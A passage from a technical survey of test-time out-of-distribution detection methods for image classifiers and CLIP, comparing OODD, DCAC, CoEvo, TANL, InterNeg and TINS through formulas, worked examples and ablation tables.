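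The most outlying test images go into a priority queue, a list of limited length sorted by $S_{in}$. The image at the front has the highest $S_{in}$, so it is the least outlying one stored. A new image enters only if its $S_{in}$ is lower than that of the front image, which it replaces if the queue is full. For example, if a full queue of three holds images with scores of 0.30, 0.41 and 0.55, a new image with 0.48 replaces the one with 0.55. An image with 0.50 can then no longer enter. The real queues hold 512 images for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for ImageNet.

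The final score subtracts the similarity to the stored outliers:

$$S(v) = S_{in}(v) - \cos\left(v, u_{(5)}\right)$$

Here $u_{(5)}$ is the stored outlier with the fifth-highest similarity to the image. If two images both have an $S_{in}$ of 0.55 but fifth-highest similarities of 0.70 and 0.35, their final scores are −0.15 and 0.20. Using the fifth match offers some protection against contamination, because an ID image in the queue cannot lower the scores of similar ID images on its own.

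This gate is static because $S_{in}$ depends only on the ID dictionary, but it has no fixed cut-off. The queue therefore keeps the most outlying images available, even if few are real outliers. Yang and colleagues found that very long queues include more ID images and make outlier detection worse. Their theoretical analysis also shows a benefit only if the share of real outliers in the queue exceeds a bound that depends on constants they do not estimate.

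An empty queue makes the early scores unstable, so OODD first fills it with crops from ID training images, this time choosing crops the classifier is unsure about. One might show only the grass behind a dog, for example. OODD also puts some of these low-confidence crops, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 128 for ImageNet, in a fixed bank. The final score treats them as stored outliers, but test images never replace them, which reduces sudden changes as the queue's contents are replaced.

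### OODD's results on ordinary classifiers

On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, OODD reached an FPR95 of 24.74%, compared with 50.74% for the detector ViM. This difference is the 26-point improvement that Yang and colleagues report. The plain nearest-neighbour detector had 53.65%. TULIP, a test-time method that corrects a classifier's uncertainty using prior assumptions about ID images and outliers, did worse than both, at 58.17%.

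OODD's results on individual outlier sets vary widely around the average. It accepted 3.2% of the handwritten digits from MNIST and 9.4% of the house numbers from SVHN, but 35.8% of Textures and 50.6% of Places365. Digits look very much alike, so a few hundred stored examples are enough to help detect most of the others.

It did less well on other benchmarks. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, its FPR95 was 56.98%, slightly worse than TULIP's 55.07%. On ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images, it beat the plain nearest-neighbour detector (27.63% against 34.13%) but not ViM (24.67%). On the near-OOD images, it was no better than the nearest-neighbour detector.

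Yang and colleagues tested the components separately on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

| Components | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain nearest-neighbour score | 60.57 | 30.35 |
| With selected ID crops | 58.92 | 26.97 |
| With the queue | 53.85 | 21.47 |
| With the fixed bank | 59.14 | 37.09 |
| All three | 53.70 | 20.89 |

The queue accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The fixed bank alone makes far-OOD detection almost seven points worse, presumably because pieces of ID images don't represent very different outliers well.

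The start-up crops hardly change the final result either, since starting without them gives 21.47% on far-OOD images. They help mostly at the beginning. In a stream of 10,000 ID images and 100 outliers, AUROC over the first ten batches was most stable with the crops. Starting with examples of the test outliers lowers the far-OOD figure to 16.83%, but this requires having those examples in advance.

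### How OODD came to CLIP

Yang and colleagues' main experiments use ordinary image classifiers, but they also tried the queue with CLIP, adding it to MCM and to NegLabel. On the Four-OOD benchmark, the average FPR95 was 24.8% with MCM and 18.8% with NegLabel. The DCAC paper lists only the 24.8% as OODD's result with CLIP, which makes OODD look six points worse than it is with NegLabel.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a ranked store with a size limit for *TINS*, a later CLIP method with the same first author. Their store holds learned text vectors instead of images, ranked by their distance from the ID classes. They also criticise OODD and AdaNeg for largely overlooking the hard ID images that can end up among the stored outliers.

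### DCAC: a cache for each predicted class

OODD's queue ignores which class the classifier predicted for an outlier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DCAC*, found that the predicted class is informative. Among images predicted as the same class, outliers with unconfident predictions resembled outliers with confident predictions more, on average, than they resembled ID images. This was true of both CLIP and ResNet-50.

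Wu and colleagues suggest two causes. Trained classifiers often rely on backgrounds, so outliers with similar backgrounds end up in the same class. In CLIP, the text vectors of some classes are unexpectedly close to images that look nothing like the class. Whatever the cause, an outlier with a low-confidence prediction can help detect a similar outlier that the model would otherwise accept with high confidence.

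DCAC keeps a cache of up to 20 images for each ID class and stores an image if the entropy of its class probabilities is high. Unlike AdaNeg's entropy, DCAC's measures how evenly the probability is spread over the ID classes, and a high value is treated as a sign of an outlier. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the entropy on ID training images. If ID test images have similar entropies to the training images, about 5% of them will be admitted by mistake, or about 2,500 in a stream of 50,000 ID images.

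Each admitted image goes into the cache of its predicted class, with its probabilities for all classes. When a cache is full, a new image replaces the oldest one. The gate is static because it uses the original predictions, not the corrected ones.

The correction changes the classifier's raw outputs, called logits, before any outlier score is computed from them. For class $c$ with logit $z_c$, the new value is

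$$\hat z_c = z_c - \alpha \sum_{n} p_{n,c}\,\cos(v, u_n)$$

The sum runs over the cached images of all classes. The vector of cached image $n$ is $u_n$, and $p_{n,c}$ is the predicted probability that the image belongs to class $c$. DCAC keeps the 20 largest probabilities of each cached image and sets the others to zero. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.9 for ImageNet.

Suppose the caches hold two images. The first has a cosine of 0.9 with the new image and probabilities of 0.3 for "lakeside" and 0.2 for "seashore". The second has a cosine of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1 for "lakeside". The logit for "lakeside" then falls by $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1)$, or about 0.29, and the logit for "seashore" falls by about 0.16. The logit for "accordion" stays the same. If the new image was confidently classified as "lakeside", that confidence drops.

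The formula weights cached images by cosine similarity, without AdaNeg's sharp exponential, so even weakly similar images contribute. The reduction for a class therefore depends partly on how many uncertain images CLIP has tentatively assigned to it, much as in CLIPScope. Wu and colleagues do not test the correction without the similarities, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from visual resemblance. As in AdaNeg, an image that passes the gate is stored before it gets its final score, which here lowers its own logits whether or not it is an outlier.

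### DCAC's gains with CLIP-based scores

DCAC can be added to any score that uses logits. If the score also uses negative labels, DCAC corrects only the part for the ID classes. The table shows FPR95 in percent before and after adding DCAC to MCM and to CSP, which refines NegLabel with a better pool of negative labels.

| Test | MCM | MCM + DCAC | CSP | CSP + DCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-OOD average | 42.63 | 24.25 | 17.51 | 14.32 |
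| NINCO | 79.50 | 75.34 | 69.01 | 66.71 |
| SSB-hard | 89.90 | 83.40 | 82.74 | 78.90 |

DCAC improves MCM by far the most, but CSP alone is still better than MCM with DCAC. DCAC also consistently improves detection on the two near-OOD sets, though most outliers there still go undetected. When the ID dataset was ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, DCAC lowered MCM's FPR95 from 30.1% to 11.8%, but it lowered it only from 13.9% to 11.2% when the ID dataset was a set of aircraft models.

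Starting with stored outliers helps OODD but not DCAC. With MCM on the Four-OOD benchmark, DCAC scored 24.25% when its caches started empty (the figure in the table) and a worse 25.76% when they started with 800 images cropped from ID training images. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of these crops still look like ID images. Early scores were unstable however the caches were initialized, but most unstable when they started empty.

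In a stream where the type of outlier changed over time, DCAC's separate caches did better throughout than a single pool of 20,000 images. A single pool can fill up with landscapes while Places images are arriving, and these are of little use once the outliers are plants and animals. The limit of 20 images per class prevents this.

DCAC uses its cached images only one by one, as Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *DynProto*, a follow-up from the same group. DynProto instead clusters the images in each cache and averages each cluster into an outlier proxy, which it compares with class averages from the ID training images. After a start-up phase, it also replaces the static gate with an adaptive one. For each batch, it picks the threshold that best splits the scores into two compact groups, then stores the images in the lower group. The split always produces a lower group, even if the batch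 contains no outliers.

### What each method stores and needs

| | CLIPScope | OODD | DCAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from the stream | One count per class | Up to 2,048 image vectors | Up to 20 image vectors per class, with their probabilities |
| Images that enter | All | Those least similar to ID training images | Those with high entropy |
| What leaves | Nothing | The least outlying image | The oldest image in the class |
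| Needed beyond class names | A general word list | ID training images | ID training images, to set the threshold |

CLIPScope's 1,000 counts for ImageNet take up a few kilobytes. DCAC adds 134 MB of memory to CLIP and slows it from 523 to 511 images a second. Most of this memory holds 1,000 probabilities for each stored image, although the correction uses only 20 of them. OODD's queue is small, but its ID dictionary takes about 5.2 GB with ResNet-50, because it stores 2,048 numbers for each of half of ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million training images.

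The need for ID images matters more for a CLIP user, who may have only class names. DCAC uses the training images only to set one threshold, so a modest sample of unlabeled ID images should be enough. OODD in its original form needs a large set of ID images and a classifier trained on their labels. CLIPScope needs no ID images, and its word list is optional.

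## CoEvo and TANL: test images choose the negative words

AdaNeg changes the images stored under each negative word but not the words themselves. If none of NegLabel's 10,000 words fits the outliers in the stream, AdaNeg stores those outliers under poorly fitting words, even if WordNet contains better ones. Two methods use suspected outliers to search for better words while the stream is running. CoEvo (AAAI 2026) adds words to the list and keeps an image memory much like AdaNeg's. TANL (CVPR 2026) picks a new list of 1,000 words for every batch and uses its stored images only to choose those words.

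Neither method needs gradient steps. The text encoder turns the whole vocabulary into vectors once, in advance, so a search only compares image vectors with these text vectors.

### One update in CoEvo

In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise AdaNeg's adaptation as one-sided. Their method, CoEvo, has one memory for words and another for images. The word memory holds the class names, which never change, and a list of negatives that starts with NegLabel's 10,000 words. The image memory has ten slots per label, and the first slot initially holds the label's text vector.

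Suppose the named classes are dog breeds and the next image shows a lighthouse. CoEvo first computes a preliminary score:

$$S^{pre} = \lambda S_T + (1-\lambda) S_V, \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

The text score $S_T$ applies NegLabel's formula to the current list of negatives. The visual score $S_V$ replaces the words with sample-adaptive proxies like AdaNeg's. If $S_T$ is 0.10 and $S_V$ is 0.30, the preliminary score is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.14$.

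The gate compares this score with a threshold $\delta$ that follows the stream. CoEvo splits the test scores into two groups at the point where the sum of the two groups' variances is smallest, much as DynProto does. An image enters the memory as ID if

$$S^{pre} > \delta + \gamma(1-\delta)$$

and as an outlier if

$$S^{pre} < \delta(1-\gamma)$$

With $\delta = 0.4$ and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.7 and 0.2, so the lighthouse enters as a suspected outlier. The paper's main text gives a different lower cut-off, $\delta - \gamma(1-\delta)$, but the version above appears in its algorithm and appendix and is more plausible. With a margin of 0.5, the main text's cut-off would be negative whenever $\delta$ was below one third, and no image could then enter as an outlier. The gate is adaptive because $S^{pre}$ depends on what earlier images have added to the two memories.

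CoEvo then searches the vocabulary $D$ for words $e$ that are not yet on its list of negatives $T_n$. For a suspected outlier with image vector $v$, it adds the $N = 5$ nearest words, and for a suspected ID image the five farthest:

$$\mathcal{N}_{near}(v) = \underset{e \in D \setminus T_n}{\text{Top-}N}\ \cos(v,e), \qquad \mathcal{N}_{far}(v) = \underset{e \in D \setminus T_n}{\text{Top-}N}\ \big(-\cos(v,e)\big)$$

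The lighthouse image might lead to "beacon" and "headland" being added, which would help with the next coastal photograph. The reason for adding far words is less obvious. Tang and colleagues argue that these words cover more of the space of unknown things. A word extremely unlike a husky will hardly affect the scores of huskies, but the husky image also gives no reason to expect that the word will match a future outlier.

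These formulas only add words, and Tang and colleagues describe no rule for removing them. If each admitted image added five words, a vocabulary of 70,000 words (the size TANL uses) would run out after 12,000 such images. Jiang and colleagues' tests with longer fixed lists suggest that detection would get worse well before that, so an implementation probably needs some limit.

Each new word also gets a row in the image memory. CoEvo stores the lighthouse image in the row of the negative label whose proxy is most similar to it. When a row is full, CoEvo applies AdaNeg's entropy rule, but its entropy measures how evenly an image's similarity is spread over the rows. CoEvo therefore tends to keep images that clearly belong to one row, whereas AdaNeg tends to keep images with extreme scores.

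Taken literally, the formulas for the filing rule may also put many images into a few rows. Image vectors lie closer to one another than to text, so a new image tends to go into a row that already holds an image rather than one that holds only a word, even if the word fits better. Tang and colleagues don't report how the images are distributed.

### How CoEvo weighs words against images

After the update, CoEvo computes both scores again and swaps their weights:

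$$S^{post} = (1-\lambda) S_T^{post} + \lambda S_V^{post}$$

The words have 80% of the weight in the preliminary score and 20% in the final one. Tang and colleagues reason that words are more reliable while the image memory is sparse, but that stored images give sharper boundaries once the memory has adapted. However, the weights switch between each image's two scores rather than gradually over the stream, so the visual side gets 80% even in the first image's final score. This should do little harm, since a row without images still holds its text vector and the two scores start out nearly equal.

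The swap affects images that pass the gate more. In the published order of steps, CoEvo stores such an image before it computes the final score, so the image is compared with a row that contains its own vector. That vector gets about nine times the weight of a neighbour with a cosine of 0.6, so the proxy is almost a copy of the image. As a result, $S_V^{post}$ falls close to 0 for a suspected outlier, giving a final score of about 0.2 or less, and rises close to 1 for a suspected ID image, giving a final score of about 0.8 or more.

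The final score of a stored image therefore mostly confirms the gate's decision. AdaNeg also stores an image before scoring it, but its memory can add at most 0.1 to the score. CoEvo's ablations do not separate a stored image's effect on its own score from the effect of other stored images.

### What the parts of CoEvo contribute

The table shows averages in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark.

| Words updated | Images updated | FPR95 | AUROC |
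|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 24.97 | 94.56 |
| Yes | No | 21.77 | 95.38 |
| No | Yes | 17.41 | 96.99 |
| Yes | Yes | 10.22 | 97.95 |

Updating the images alone lowers FPR95 by 7.6 points, more than twice the 3.2 points from updating the words alone. Updating both lowers it by 14.8 points, four more than the sum, which supports the claim that the two memories improve each other. Better words probably help the image memory through the gate, because they make the preliminary score more accurate and so keep more wrong images out. The extra gain could also come from the rows that new words add, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Tang and colleagues also don't test the near and far words separately, so the far words may contribute little.

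The advantage of swapping the weights over keeping them was largest around $\lambda = 0.8$. The adaptive threshold beat every fixed threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Larger margins $\gamma$ improved detection up to a point, though the paper's list of settings gives no value for $\gamma$. Performance declined slightly when the rows were much longer than ten slots, which Tang and colleagues attribute to old or less relevant images. Retrieving more than about five words per image brought no further gain and sometimes made results worse.

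CoEvo is slower than the methods it builds on. On an RTX 3090 graphics card with batches of 128, it processes 408 images a second, compared with 504 for AdaNeg and 962 for NegLabel. Its image memory starts out as large as AdaNeg's, and each new word adds 20 kilobytes.

### TANL: a word's activation

TANL, short for test-time activated negative labels, ranks the whole vocabulary by how well each word separates past outliers from past ID images. For a set of images $X$, *Activation Matters* defines the activation of a word $w$ as the average probability that CLIP gives to it:

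$$\text{Act}(X,w) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} \frac{e^{\cos(v,w)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(v,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(v,w_j)/\tau}}$$

The denominator covers all $C$ class names and all $N$ words in the vocabulary, which here has about 70,000 nouns and adjectives. A word therefore gets a high activation only if it fits the images better than most others. Averaging the raw cosines worked much worse, probably because the cosines for good and bad matches are too close together.

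A useful negative word should be active on outliers and inactive on ID images, so TANL ranks words by the difference

$$\text{Act}(X_{neg},w) - \text{Act}(X_{pos},w)$$

where $X_{neg}$ holds suspected outliers and $X_{pos}$ holds suspected ID images. The top $M = 1{,}000$ words become the negative labels.

The subtraction matters because some of NegLabel's words match ID images better than outliers. With true labels from ImageNet and Places, *Activation Matters* found that a small group of words matched the outliers strongly, most matched both sides about equally, and some matched the ID images better. Including that last group made detection much worse. A theoretical argument adapted from NegLabel supports this. Let $p_1$ be the average probability that an ID image matches a negative word, and $p_2$ the same probability for an outlier. Under the model's assumptions, adding words reduces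 the share of accepted outliers only if $p_1 < p_2$.

### The queues and the gate

In a real stream, TANL estimates activation from two first-in-first-out queues of 300 image vectors each. The outlier queue starts with the features of 300 random-noise images. The ID queue starts with text vectors of randomly chosen class names, because no ID images are available yet.

The gate applies AdaNeg's two inequalities to TANL's score, which changes as the selected words change. By default, TANL sets the threshold much as CoEvo does, from its most recent 20,000 test images. When *Activation Matters* instead kept computing the gate's score from the words selected at the start, FPR95 rose from 60.06% to 63.00% on near-OOD images and from 17.21% to 19.04% on far-OOD images.

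TANL also averages the activations over the current batch's suspected outliers and ID images, and gives these averages 5% of the weight and the queues 95%. It then selects the words, scores the batch and updates the queues.

The suspected outliers in a batch share its 5% of the outlier activation, so each can have more influence when the batch is small. If a batch of 256 contains 128 suspected outliers, each contributes about 0.04%. In a batch of one, a single suspected outlier contributes the full 5%, compared with about 0.3% for each image in the queue. The words that best match that image can then rise to the top just before TANL computes its final score. TANL still works with a batch size of one, though larger batches give better results.

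### A score that depends on rank

NegLabel's score treats all negative words alike. TANL instead calculates the score with only the top word, then with the top two, and so on up to all $M$, and averages the results:

$$S_{aa}(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(v,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(v,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\cos(v,n_j)/\tau}}$$

The word with the highest activation, $n_1$, appears in all 1,000 denominators, the word at rank 501 appears in 500, and the last word appears in one.

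In this illustrative example, the only named class is "zebra", the vocabulary has four words, and TANL selects two of them. The outlier queue first holds noise images, then photographs of textures. The table shows each word's average probability on each set of images and the resulting difference in activation.

| Word | Suspected ID images | Noise images | Texture photographs | Difference at the start | Difference later |
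|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corduroy | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| gravel | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| trombone | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| savanna | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

TANL first selects "trombone" and "gravel". After the texture photographs arrive, "corduroy" rises from third place to first and "trombone" falls to third, so TANL now selects "corduroy" and "gravel". "Savanna" stays last because it also fits photographs of zebras.

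Now a close-up of striped corduroy arrives, with a cosine of 0.26 to "zebra", 0.28 to "corduroy", 0.22 to "gravel" and 0.15 to "trombone". With the first list, the score is 1.00 using only "trombone" and 0.98 using both words, so the average is 0.99 and the detector accepts the cloth as a zebra. With the second list, both scores are approximately $1/(1+e^2)$, and the average is 0.12. The order within the list matters too. If "gravel" came before "corduroy", the two scores would be 0.98 and 0.12, for an average of 0.55.

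TANL's highest-ranked words for the real Textures dataset were similar: "grating", "polka dot" and "pothole". The lowest-ranked were "dwarf birch", "capuchin" and "iditarod". ImageNet has classes for capuchin monkeys and dog sleds (the Iditarod is a sled-dog race), so at least two of these three would have been poor negatives. For the near-OOD set SSB-hard, the top three included "nyala", an antelope.

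### What the parts of TANL contribute

On OpenOOD with ImageNet-1K as ID, the new word selection alone lowered NegLabel's FPR95 from 69.45% to 61.57% on near-OOD images and from 23.73% to 17.52% on far-OOD images. Adding both the batch information and the rank-based score lowered these figures only slightly further, to 60.06% and 17.21%.

The score has a larger effect on the Four-OOD benchmark. The table shows the average FPR95 in percent. Every row except the first uses TANL's selected words.

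| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| NegLabel, with its own words | 25.40 |
| NegLabel's formula | 12.91 |
| Activation weight outside the exponential | 10.95 |
| Activation weight inside the exponential | 99.96 |
| Rank-based score (TANL) | 9.81 |

The choice of words again accounts for most of the gain, but weighting them by rank removes another three points. Explicitly weighting each word's term in the denominator removes about two of those three. Putting the weight inside the exponential fails completely, because the low temperature magnifies it. A weight of 2 turns a cosine of 0.20 into 0.40, which multiplies the term by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so a few words outweigh every class name.

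The outlier queue is much more informative than the ID queue. Selecting words by outlier activation alone clearly beat selecting them by ID activation alone, although using both was best. Longer queues helped up to about 300 images. The best threshold differed between near-OOD and far-OOD images, and the automatic threshold did about as well as hand-picked ones. A small gap improved far-OOD detection, while near-OOD detection worked better with an even smaller one. The developers tuned the queue length, gap, number of words and batch weight on ImageNet, which also supplied the main results, and kept them fixed for other datasets.

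Detection gradually worsened as the list grew beyond 1,000 words, because the added words were less active, though the rank-based score reduced the damage. Once test images rank the words, first filtering them by their distance from the class names adds little. Unfiltered nouns and adjectives from WordNet gave an FPR95 of 60.52% on near-OOD images and 17.34% on far-OOD images, close to the results with the default vocabulary, which NegLabel's distance rule had filtered.

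TANL needs words for the incoming outliers, and CLIP has to recognize them. *Activation Matters* notes that WordNet has few medical terms and that CLIP recognizes medical images only to a limited extent. AdaNeg and CoEvo depend less on vocabulary because a stored image can represent an outlier that has no suitable name.

### TANL's running cost

With batches of 256 and the ViT-B/16 encoder, TANL processes 527 images a second, about 11% more than AdaNeg and 11% fewer than NegLabel. With a ResNet-50 encoder, it processes 790 images a second, and its FPR95 on the Four-OOD benchmark increases only from 9.81% to 10.37%. TANL compares images with a larger vocabulary than AdaNeg does, but it doesn't have to build thousands of image proxies for each image.

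TANL also needs less storage than CoEvo, whose memory grows with the stream. TANL's two queues hold 600 vectors in total, or about 1.2 MB, and its text vectors for 70,000 words take up about 143 MB. Both sizes stay fixed as more test images arrive.

### What one wrong judgement changes

If "husky" is a named class and the gate misclassifies a husky as an outlier, CoEvo stores the photograph under a negative label, where it lowers the visual scores of similar huskies. CoEvo also adds the five nearest words not yet on the list, which might include "sled dog". NegLabel selects words by distance to try to exclude such words, but Tang and colleagues describe no similar check for the words CoEvo adds. A photograph with lower entropy may later replace the husky's, but the added words stay on the list and count as much as any others.

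TANL's detector never compares a new image with the queue directly, so the husky affects only the ranking of words. If CLIP gives 30% of the husky's probability to "sled dog", that word's average over 300 images rises by 0.001. This is a large change, since "polka dot", the second-ranked word for Textures, had a value of only 0.0018. A single error can therefore put a harmful word on the list or move it up. Moving from rank 600 to rank 100 increases the number of denominators that contain the word from 401 to 901. The ID queue often can't cancel the error, because its 300 slots cannot represent all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. However, the husky leaves the outlier queue after 300 more suspected outliers enter.

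The opposite mistake, accepting a texture photograph as ID, mainly affects CoEvo's image memory. CoEvo stores the photograph under a class name, which raises the visual scores of similar textures. The five far words that the photograph adds are unlikely to do much harm. In TANL, the same photograph lowers the rank of words such as "grating", which the detector needs to recognise the next texture.

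## InterNeg, TINS, TTL and ANTS: new negative text from suspected outliers

CoEvo and TANL are limited to words from their existing vocabulary. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 create new negative text from the suspected outliers, but each needs something the earlier methods don't. InterNeg, TINS and TTL take gradient steps during the stream, so they are not training-free, although CLIP's weights stay fixed. InterNeg and TINS also need labelled ID images. ANTS takes no gradient steps and needs no ID images, but it calls a second, much larger model.

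### Modality inversion

CLIP's text encoder looks up a vector for each word or word fragment in a fixed table, then processes the sequence of vectors. It accepts any vector in that sequence, even one that matches no word. Modality inversion uses this to turn an image into text. For a suspected outlier with image vector $v$, it works as follows.

1. Place one or more new vectors, the pseudo-word, after the words "a photo of".
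2. Run the sequence through the text encoder to get a text vector $t$.
3. Compute the loss $1-\cos(t,v)$.
4. Adjust the pseudo-word by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat from step 2.

The result is a text vector that fits the image better than an ordinary word would. It can be added to the list of negatives alongside ordinary words, whereas a stored image vector could outweigh every class name in NegLabel's denominator.

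### InterNeg: selecting text by its distance from ID images

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, point out that CLIP was trained only to compare images with texts. NegLabel, however, selects its words by comparing texts with texts, and AdaNeg compares images with images. A word whose text is far from a class name can still match images of that class. In one of their examples, an ImageNet picture of a triceratops matched the negative word "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than "triceratops".

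Their method, InterNeg, therefore measures how well each word fits ID images. It takes 16 labelled training images per class and averages their vectors into an ID prototype $\mu_i$. A word with text vector $w$ can become a negative only if, for every class $i$,

$$\cos(w,\mu_i) < \cos(t_i,\mu_i)$$

A candidate word must be less similar to the average image of each class than the class's own name is. Suppose "husky" has a cosine of 0.30 with the average husky image. "Sled dog", with a cosine of 0.31, fails the test. "Gondola", with 0.12, passes the test for the husky class but must also pass it for the other 999 classes. InterNeg keeps the 2,000 passing words with the greatest average distance from the ID prototypes.

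During the stream, InterNeg inverts every image that scores below 0.35 and applies the same test to the resulting text. It stores up to 2,000 learned texts and, once it reaches that limit, keeps those farthest from the ID prototypes. The learned texts and the original words enter one NegLabel denominator.

The table shows the average FPR95 in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark. The columns differ in how InterNeg selects its original words, and the rows differ in how it filters the learned texts.

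| Learned texts | Words chosen by class names | Words chosen by ID images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.40 | 24.12 |
| Filtered by class names | 20.84 | 19.99 |
| Filtered by ID images | 14.76 | 14.04 |

Choosing better words gains about one point. The learned texts account for most of the improvement, but only if they are filtered with ID images. The version that uses class names throughout scores 20.84%, worse than the 18.9% that AdaNeg reaches without any gradient steps. On this evidence, inversion does not beat a simple image memory unless the user can supply ID images.

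InterNeg needs fewer than 16 images per class. According to Xu and colleagues, four are enough to beat the earlier methods, but one is not. They still call the method zero-shot because it uses the images only to compute averages, and they argue that such images are already available for deployed systems in fields such as driving and medicine. That is plausible for a hospital, but collecting 4,000 labelled images, four for each of 1,000 classes, is a considerable demand on someone who has only a list of class names.

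### TINS: a penalty for resembling ID images

If the gate mistakes a husky for an outlier, inversion produces an excellent description of a husky and offers it as a negative. TINS, by Yang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the inversion loss to make this less likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1-\cos(t,v) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.3$$

The first part of the loss pulls the text towards the suspected outlier, and the second pushes it away from the ID prototypes. Suppose one candidate text has a cosine of 0.70 with the image and an average cosine of 0.30 with the prototypes. Its loss is $0.30 + 0.3 \times 1.30 = 0.69$. Another has cosines of 0.66 and 0.10, for a loss of $0.34 + 0.3 \times 1.10 = 0.67$. The second text has the lower TINS loss, even though it fits the image slightly less well.

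The penalty is an average over all classes, so a single class barely affects it. With 1,000 classes, raising the text's cosine similarity to the husky prototype by 0.2 adds only 0.00006 to the loss. The penalty therefore pushes texts away from ID images in general. InterNeg's test, which TINS also applies, protects better against a husky image misjudged as an outlier, because the text learned from it would probably fit the average husky image better than the word "husky" does. For the same reason, the test would reject the text of an unlisted breed that looks like a husky, so it may make near-OOD images harder to detect.

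TINS uses 16 labelled images per class in its main setting and takes 30 gradient steps per suspected outlier. It starts each pseudo-word from whichever of its 2,000 original negatives has the lowest loss for that image. This gave better detection than a random start at every number of steps Yang and colleagues tried.

TINS keeps a ranked bank of 2,000 learned texts, which could fill with texts about early outliers and shut out later ones that lie closer to the ID classes. To prevent this, TINS puts rejected and displaced texts in a buffer, which does not affect the scores. When the buffer has collected 2,000 texts, TINS adds the best 1,000 to the bank's 2,000 and randomly draws a new bank of 2,000 from the combined set. Each text has a two-in-three chance of a place, whatever its rank. TINS then empties the buffer.

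### How a growing bank lowers every score

Each new text in the bank adds a positive term to NegLabel's denominator, so the scores of both ID images and outliers fall as the bank grows.

Suppose an ID image has a cosine of 0.28 with its own class name, much lower cosines with the other 999 class names, and a cosine of 0.20 with each of 2,000 negatives. At a temperature of 0.01, each negative adds $e^{-8}$, or 0.00034, relative to the matching class. Together they add 0.67, so the score is $1/1.67$, or 0.60. If the bank contributes another 2,000 texts with the same cosine as the negatives, the score drops to 0.43, and the same image may fall below a threshold it passed earlier.

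TINS divides the negatives into $G$ groups of equal size and replaces the sum over negatives with an average:

$$S(v) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{P}{P + C\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_g|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{G}_g} e^{\cos(v,t)/\tau}}, \qquad P=\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{\cos(v,t_i)/\tau}$$

Here $|\mathcal{G}_g|$ is the number of texts in group $g$, and the factor $C$ keeps the negative term comparable to the sum over $C$ class names. In the example, the negatives now add $1{,}000 \times e^{-8}$, or 0.34, and the score is 0.75 with either 2,000 or 4,000 negative texts.

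The average corrects for the bank's size. The groups limit the effect of a chance match, as in NegLabel. They also limit how much an image's own learned text can help reject it, since both InterNeg and TINS add a suspected outlier's text to the bank before computing its final score. In a single denominator, that text alone can push the score close to 0. With five groups, it can lower the TINS score by at most a fifth of the full scale, unless other images add similar texts.

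TINS shuffles the negatives before grouping them. Without shuffling, the learned texts would all be at the end of the list, so with 2,000 words, 2,000 learned texts and five groups, two groups would contain only words. Suppose there are two groups and an outlier matches several learned texts. If one group's negatives add up to 8 times $P$ and the other's add up to zero, the group scores are 0.11 and 1, which average 0.56. If the same total is split evenly, both groups score 0.20. Yang and colleagues prove that a more even split of a fixed total never raises the average. Shuffling can also lower the scores of ID images, so it helps only because ID images match few negatives.

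### What the parts of TINS contribute

The table shows average FPR95 in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark.

| Grouped score | Shuffling | Penalty | Buffer | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 44.32 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 24.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 18.30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 9.87 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 9.96 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6.68 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.72 |

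The penalty gives the method its name ("ID-prototype-separated"), but it contributes the least of the three parts that affect the results. When shuffling is already used, adding the penalty removes 3.2 points, while shuffling without the penalty removes 14.1. The buffer makes no difference here because each test contains only one outlier dataset, and Yang and colleagues designed it for streams in which the outliers change.

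TINS's starting point of 44.32% is puzzling because inverted texts in a single denominator, with no penalty, are essentially InterNeg, which reports 14.04%. One possible reason is the temperature. TINS uses 0.01, at which one well-matched negative can outweigh all the class names, while Xu and colleagues list 1.0 for InterNeg. But at 1.0 every image would score about one third at the start and about one fifth once the bank was full, so all of them would eventually fall below the threshold of 0.35. InterNeg would then have to invert every image, which does not fit its modest running time, so the listed value may be a mistake. Until someone reruns both methods with the same code, it is safer to credit grouping with fixing a problem in TINS's own baseline than with a 20-point gain over InterNeg.

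### TTL: a second prompt for every class

*TTL* (test-time textual learning; Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses neither ID images nor a word list in its basic form. It gives every class a second prompt, the OOD prompt, which starts out identical to the ordinary one, such as "a photo of a husky". Gradient descent changes only the vectors for "a photo of a", not the class name.

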